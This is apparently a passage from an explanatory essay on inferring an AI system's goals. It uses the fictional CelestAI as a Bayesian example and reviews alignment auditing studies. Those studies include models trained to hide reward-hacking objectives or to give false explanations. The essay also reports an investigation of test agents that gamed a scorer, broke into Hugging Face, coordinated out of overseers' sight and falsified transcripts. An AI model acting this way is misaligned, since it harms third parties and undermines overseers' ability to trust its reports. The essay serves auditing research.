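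The catch-all matters more when an observation is surprising under every named candidate. For example, the story has no mass-produced contented ponies. If their absence has a likelihood of 0.2 under each named candidate and 0.5 under the catch-all, the catch-all rises to 0.46 and M falls to 0.38. An unlisted goal is then more likely than M. The 0.5 is only a guess, but the catch-all's rise is a good reason to look for a fourth candidate.

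For a real AI system, the catch-all also has to include the possibility that the system has no utility function, as iceman argued about GPT in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*.

### Candidates made to fit

Anyone can improve a candidate's score by adjusting the candidate after reading the record. For example, an observer might propose that CelestAI follows M with Lars and P with everyone else. This combination gets the higher of M's and P's likelihoods for every act, and its product is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.2592, twice M's.

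But the observer chose this combination because it fits. There are eight ways to assign P or M to the last three acts, including P for all of them and M for all of them. If one prior is split equally among the eight, their average product is 0.9 × 0.35 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.11, so the more flexible theory scores below M's 0.13. A theory that could have fitted many different records gets less credit for fitting the actual one, an effect statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor.

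A division of this kind can still be right. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed splitting observations into groups so that a much simpler reward function could explain each group. An observer who splits CelestAI's actions this way should have a reason for treating Lars separately that doesn't come from his altered mind. A rule in Hanna's notes about different kinds of player would be a good reason.

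P, M and F all use Hanna's definition of "human". Observers worked out what it covers from the species CelestAI spared, so they can't count her treatment of those species as a successful prediction. Baker and colleagues dealt with this problem by cross-validation, which tests a model on data the researchers didn't use to choose its settings.

A reader can do something similar by setting aside part of the record for later. The four scored acts don't include that uploaded people can still suffer mentally, although CelestAI does her best to reduce this, or that they feel some pain when they "die" in the game and wake up in hospital. This suffering counts against F, since she could offer to remove it, but it hardly helps choose between P and M, because people may want a world in which some things can hurt.

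### Reporting the result

The observer should state which candidates are left, what evidence would separate them, and what each predicts about a case outside the record. The form below uses an imaginary member of the six-limbed species who uploads to finish a poem that will take a thousand years. The poet would agree to enjoy something easier if CelestAI suggested it.

| Part of the form | Entry for CelestAI |
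|---|---|
| Record and assumptions | TV Tropes' summary of iceman's story, without other writers' stories; an almost perfect planner; equal priors; likelihoods chosen by the observer |
| Candidates left, if one of the three is right | If Lars began to want the change after uploading: M 0.72, P 0.24, F 0.04. If he already wanted it: P 0.56, M 0.42, F 0.03 |
| Chance that none of them is right | 0.46 on the first reading of Lars and 0.33 on the second, using a guessed likelihood for unlisted goals |
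| What would separate P from M | A passage that shows what Lars wanted before he uploaded, or a case in which CelestAI could replace a difficult wish with an easier one |
| What would separate M from F | A case in which a person would feel happier with a lie that nobody could discover |
| What remains open under all three | Whether she also values the act of uploading; an upload that she expected to be short-lived would help |
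| Prediction from P | She helps the poet finish the poem |
| Prediction from M | She persuades the poet to want something easier |
| Prediction from F | She changes the poet or creates a false belief that the poem is finished, whichever feels better |

The form keeps all the posteriors because they have different uses. With the first set, someone predicting what CelestAI will do for Ruth should give a probability of about 0.72 that she will change Ruth into a baker. Someone choosing on CelestAI's behalf might do better to send real observations. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the reward function is uncertain, the best policy on average is the one that maximises the mean reward. For Ruth, the average score is 0.88 for real observations and 0.78 for baking, because the observations score well under both P and M, while baking would score very badly if P were right.

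## Checking the method on AI systems

Nobody can check an inferred goal for CelestAI against her program, because iceman never wrote one. Researchers can run this kind of check on language models with auditing games. One group trains a model to have some objective or habit, and a second group tries to work out what it is without being told. The first group knows what it trained the model to have, so it can tell whether the second group is right.

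### Games with a known answer

Marks and colleagues ran one of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They trained it partly on documents that described this behaviour, and then trained it to keep the objective secret. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

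Four teams are too few to show which methods work, and people who know the answer can't play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents often fixed on an early guess and stopped looking. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

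Unlike a reader of CelestAI's story, these agents could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity. The researchers found that the search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. In one run, an agent suspected from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. The researchers had also developed the agents on this same game, so 42 per cent may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar model.

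Anthropic gave another agent an easier job by telling it which behaviour to look for. In 88 per cent of runs, the agent built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two jobs are too different to compare exactly, but the gap makes sense, because it is fairly easy to say what would count against M once somebody has proposed it as CelestAI's goal, and harder to think of M in the first place.

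Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of games, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

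The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58 per cent, when the researchers gave it a second AI model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. When the agent could ask the target to continue text but had no second model to write the openings, it did no better than with conversation, and in two thirds of those runs it never tried the technique.

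Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from examples and whose training against confession had explicitly penalised answers that revealed it.

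The agents sometimes had the right evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents read it as sycophancy, a better-known fault. An observer of CelestAI could likewise mistake an unfamiliar goal for whichever of P, M and F it most resembles.

### What access to the internals adds

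In *AuditBench*, interpretability tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. On the easiest group of models, its average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with conversation alone to 46.9 per cent with a tool that used the model's internals. On models trained more strongly against confessing, such tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points on average. One tool pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, and the target then often reported faults it didn't have. With that tool, the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

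Such results make it hard to tell whether a tool reveals something new or only what a good question would have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the two by controlling how accurately their models explained their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false rule based on other facts.

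An AI guesser saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly. RelP, the most successful internal tool, estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision.

| What the guesser had | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and whatever the model said when asked why | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
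| Ten decisions and RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

When the model was honest, asking it questions worked at least as well as examining its internals. When it was dishonest, the guesser did two points worse using its answers than ignoring them, which is within the margin of error. RelP helped about equally regardless of the model's answers.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help. If the tool's output adds I nats (natural units of information) about the model's next decision, beyond what the guesser already knows from the decisions and the explanation, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most √(I/2). For example, if I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the decisions and explanation already determine the next decision, I is 0 and the tool adds nothing. Similarly, CelestAI's source code would add nothing to complete and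 correct notes from Hanna.

Most of the internal tools gave no reliable benefit. They identified which facts the model was representing, while RelP and a related method identified which facts changed its decision. Similarly, finding "consent" represented inside CelestAI would not show that she values it, because she would also have to represent it to look for a way around it.

Even these simple rules were sometimes too hard for the guesser to infer. Given ten decisions and no explanation, it predicted 94.4 per cent of further decisions correctly when the rule used one fact, but only 57.2 per cent when the rule used four. It could have done about as well on the four-fact rules by always giving the more common answer, since the two answers were roughly equally common.

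Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that such results depend partly on how researchers make the test models. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a different method, keeping the same hidden rules. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from an ordinary model's. One internal tool that had been no use on the originals recovered the rules better in the retrained models whose general abilities had improved most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools failed because the models were damaged.

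Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models that they had trained to have a medical bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding age bias. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models that mentioned the bias in their own reasoning (correlation 0.79). The training covered only which answer to give, so it had not taught the models to hide their reasons.

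### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Auditing games test whether somebody can find one planted behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues instead tried to recover a whole utility function that nobody had planted. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and required it to choose between them by answering with one letter. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

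They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a coffee mug has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(0.8) is 0.79, so the model should choose the parrot about 79 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible.

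A formula with so many adjustable numbers can fit a lot of data, so Mazeika and colleagues tested it on comparisons they had not used in the fitting. The fitted utilities predicted 92 per cent of the choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made in these comparisons, and 50.3 per cent of those made by a program that answered at random.

Across 23 language models, the fit improved with the model's score on a test of general knowledge, which the researchers used as a measure of scale (correlation 0.76). Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, less than one per cent of triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from a model choosing at random in each comparison. The researchers also compared the utility of a gamble with the expected utility of its possible results. The difference shrank as models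 became more capable, as it should if they are getting closer to meeting von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these values are alarming, such as a model valuing itself above people. Other researchers doubt that a model's answers reveal such stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind studies that use surveys to decide which culture's values a model shares. The assumptions are that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They concluded that the survey method has significant limitations.

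Their study concerns culture and doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, since a model that answered at random couldn't produce a 92 per cent fit. But it raises the question of whether that fit extends beyond one format of question. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of the options, which prevents a habit of choosing A from looking like a preference for the outcome labelled A. A model that always chose A would come out as indifferent between all 500 outcomes. The averaging removes this effect of format from the utilities but doesn't show how large it was. The comparisons they held out also had the same format as the ones they used for fitting. A utility function could predict those well and still fail to predict how the model would rate each outcome out of ten, or what it would do in a task where it could bring one of them about.

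Coherent answers also have more than one possible cause. Language models learn from text by people who mostly prefer more money to less and discoveries to disasters. A model that had learned to answer like a sensible person might give very consistent answers without being disposed to act on them. The equivalent for CelestAI would be her answers to a long questionnaire about her preferences. They would be useful, but the record should list them as statements rather than actions.

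### Reading a motive from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research is an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Nobody had planted a motive in these agents, so the investigators had no known motive to compare with their conclusions.

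They did have an unusually full record. It included about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on a shared message board. OpenAI hadn't authorised the board and had meant to keep the agents apart. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. To pass, an agent had to obtain a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat.

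METR considered whether the agents carried out the attack to get the answers to their tasks or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. It wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

The best evidence for this is that the agents didn't need to steal flags. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, in which case there would be no proper solution to steal. But they still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. In the days before the attack, most messages on the board were about solving this problem, and the attack grew out of that effort. Activity against Hugging Face later fell when it produced nothing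 useful about scorers, although many agents' runs had also ended by then.

The flags show how much one entry in the record can matter. As an invented example, suppose that agents who already had the flags would attack with probability 0.1 if they wanted answers and 0.5 if they wanted to understand the scorer. The attack then favours METR's explanation by 5 to 1. An observer who didn't know about the flags might use 0.5 in both cases and learn nothing from the attack. The rival explanation remains more plausible for any agent whose task was possible, since a worked solution would have helped it.

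The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of how an agent got its flag, so the flags the agents had worked out would have passed. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would struggle to explain why they went to so much trouble.

Some agents also seemed to care about the group. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. A sacrifice would normally be good evidence that an agent wanted more than its own passing score, but these volunteers gave up very little if they believed the recruiters. METR does report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that agents joined the attack partly for this reason, even though they recognised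 that it was unethical and outside their task.

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours joined the attack quickly. Their choices aren't 533 separate pieces of evidence about what such agents want, because they were reading the same messages and many were copies of the same model.

METR expressed its confidence in words such as "seemed" and gave no probability, and it had good reasons for caution. The investigators relied on AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to read most of the material, and a small fraction of the activity was missing. Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about seven per cent of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. Where the agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. They showed little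 interest in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning better evidence than the recorded actions.

The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. A useful test would have been to tell fresh agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents had then submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, the result would have supported METR's explanation with evidence that the logs couldn't provide. But new tests can also mislead, because capable models can sometimes recognise a test and suppress their misbehaviour, as *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out.

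### Whether these systems have a utility function

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, iceman called the story a product of a time when people expected AI to think in symbols. If he is right that systems like GPT have no utility function of CelestAI's kind, a language model may have no such function for an observer to find.

*Utility Engineering* is the most direct evidence against Iceman, but it mostly concerns a different claim. Iceman denied that these systems contain a utility function, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function describes many of a model's choices well.

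They also trained a simple program to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity while it read the description. The program did little better than chance for a small model, but for the largest one it came close to matching the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So large models do represent something like the value of an outcome. That representation may not drive their choices, though. Most of the tools in *Pando* read information that was present in the model but had little to do with the decision. To answer iceman, researchers would have to change the representation and show that the model's choices changed with it, in tasks as well as in questionnaires.

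The agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved much more like the goal-seekers of 2012 than iceman's remark suggests. They divided a large goal into smaller ones, gathered resources, and kept going for days. But their goal of passing the test came from the task OpenAI had set them. The logs don't show whether the same model would pursue any one goal across different tasks, and METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

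Iceman therefore seems to be right about how people build these systems. The evidence shows that goals can explain and predict some of what the systems do, but not that any of them has one fixed utility function. An observer of a real system should assign a large prior probability to its goals depending on the task and the wording, and should first try to infer its goals in a single episode.

### From language models to a superintelligence

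Some of the difficulties in these studies come from the problem itself, so a more capable agent wouldn't remove them. Ten decisions aren't enough to identify a complicated rule. CelestAI's definition of "human" probably depends on more than four facts, and the story shows only a handful of species. An explanation is useful only if the observer has an independent reason to think it honest, such as Hanna's honesty rule.

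The success rates from the auditing games don't apply to a superintelligence. The investigator in those games was often at least as capable as its target. In *Pando*, for example, the guesser used GPT-5.1 to study models with about two billion weights, tiny by current standards. People studying a superintelligence would be less capable than their target. The researchers also knew that each model had something to find, while the observer of a real agent may be looking for a hidden goal that doesn't exist.

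Concealment would probably be harder to overcome as well, because CelestAI could plan against a particular investigator. The models in *AuditBench* weren't doing that. They concealed information because their training had rewarded them for it.

METR's case depended on the agents' private reasoning. Without that reasoning and the messages, an outsider would have seen a series of break-ins that could be explained quite well as attempts to steal the answers. A reader of "Friendship is Optimal" is closer to the outsider's position than to METR's, because the story describes what CelestAI does and says to people but includes no log of her thoughts.

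If the trend in *Utility Engineering* continued, a superintelligence's preferences would be more consistent than those of today's models, so an observer could infer more from a single choice. But the trend comes from answers to questions with nothing at stake, given by models far weaker than CelestAI, so it is weak evidence about her.
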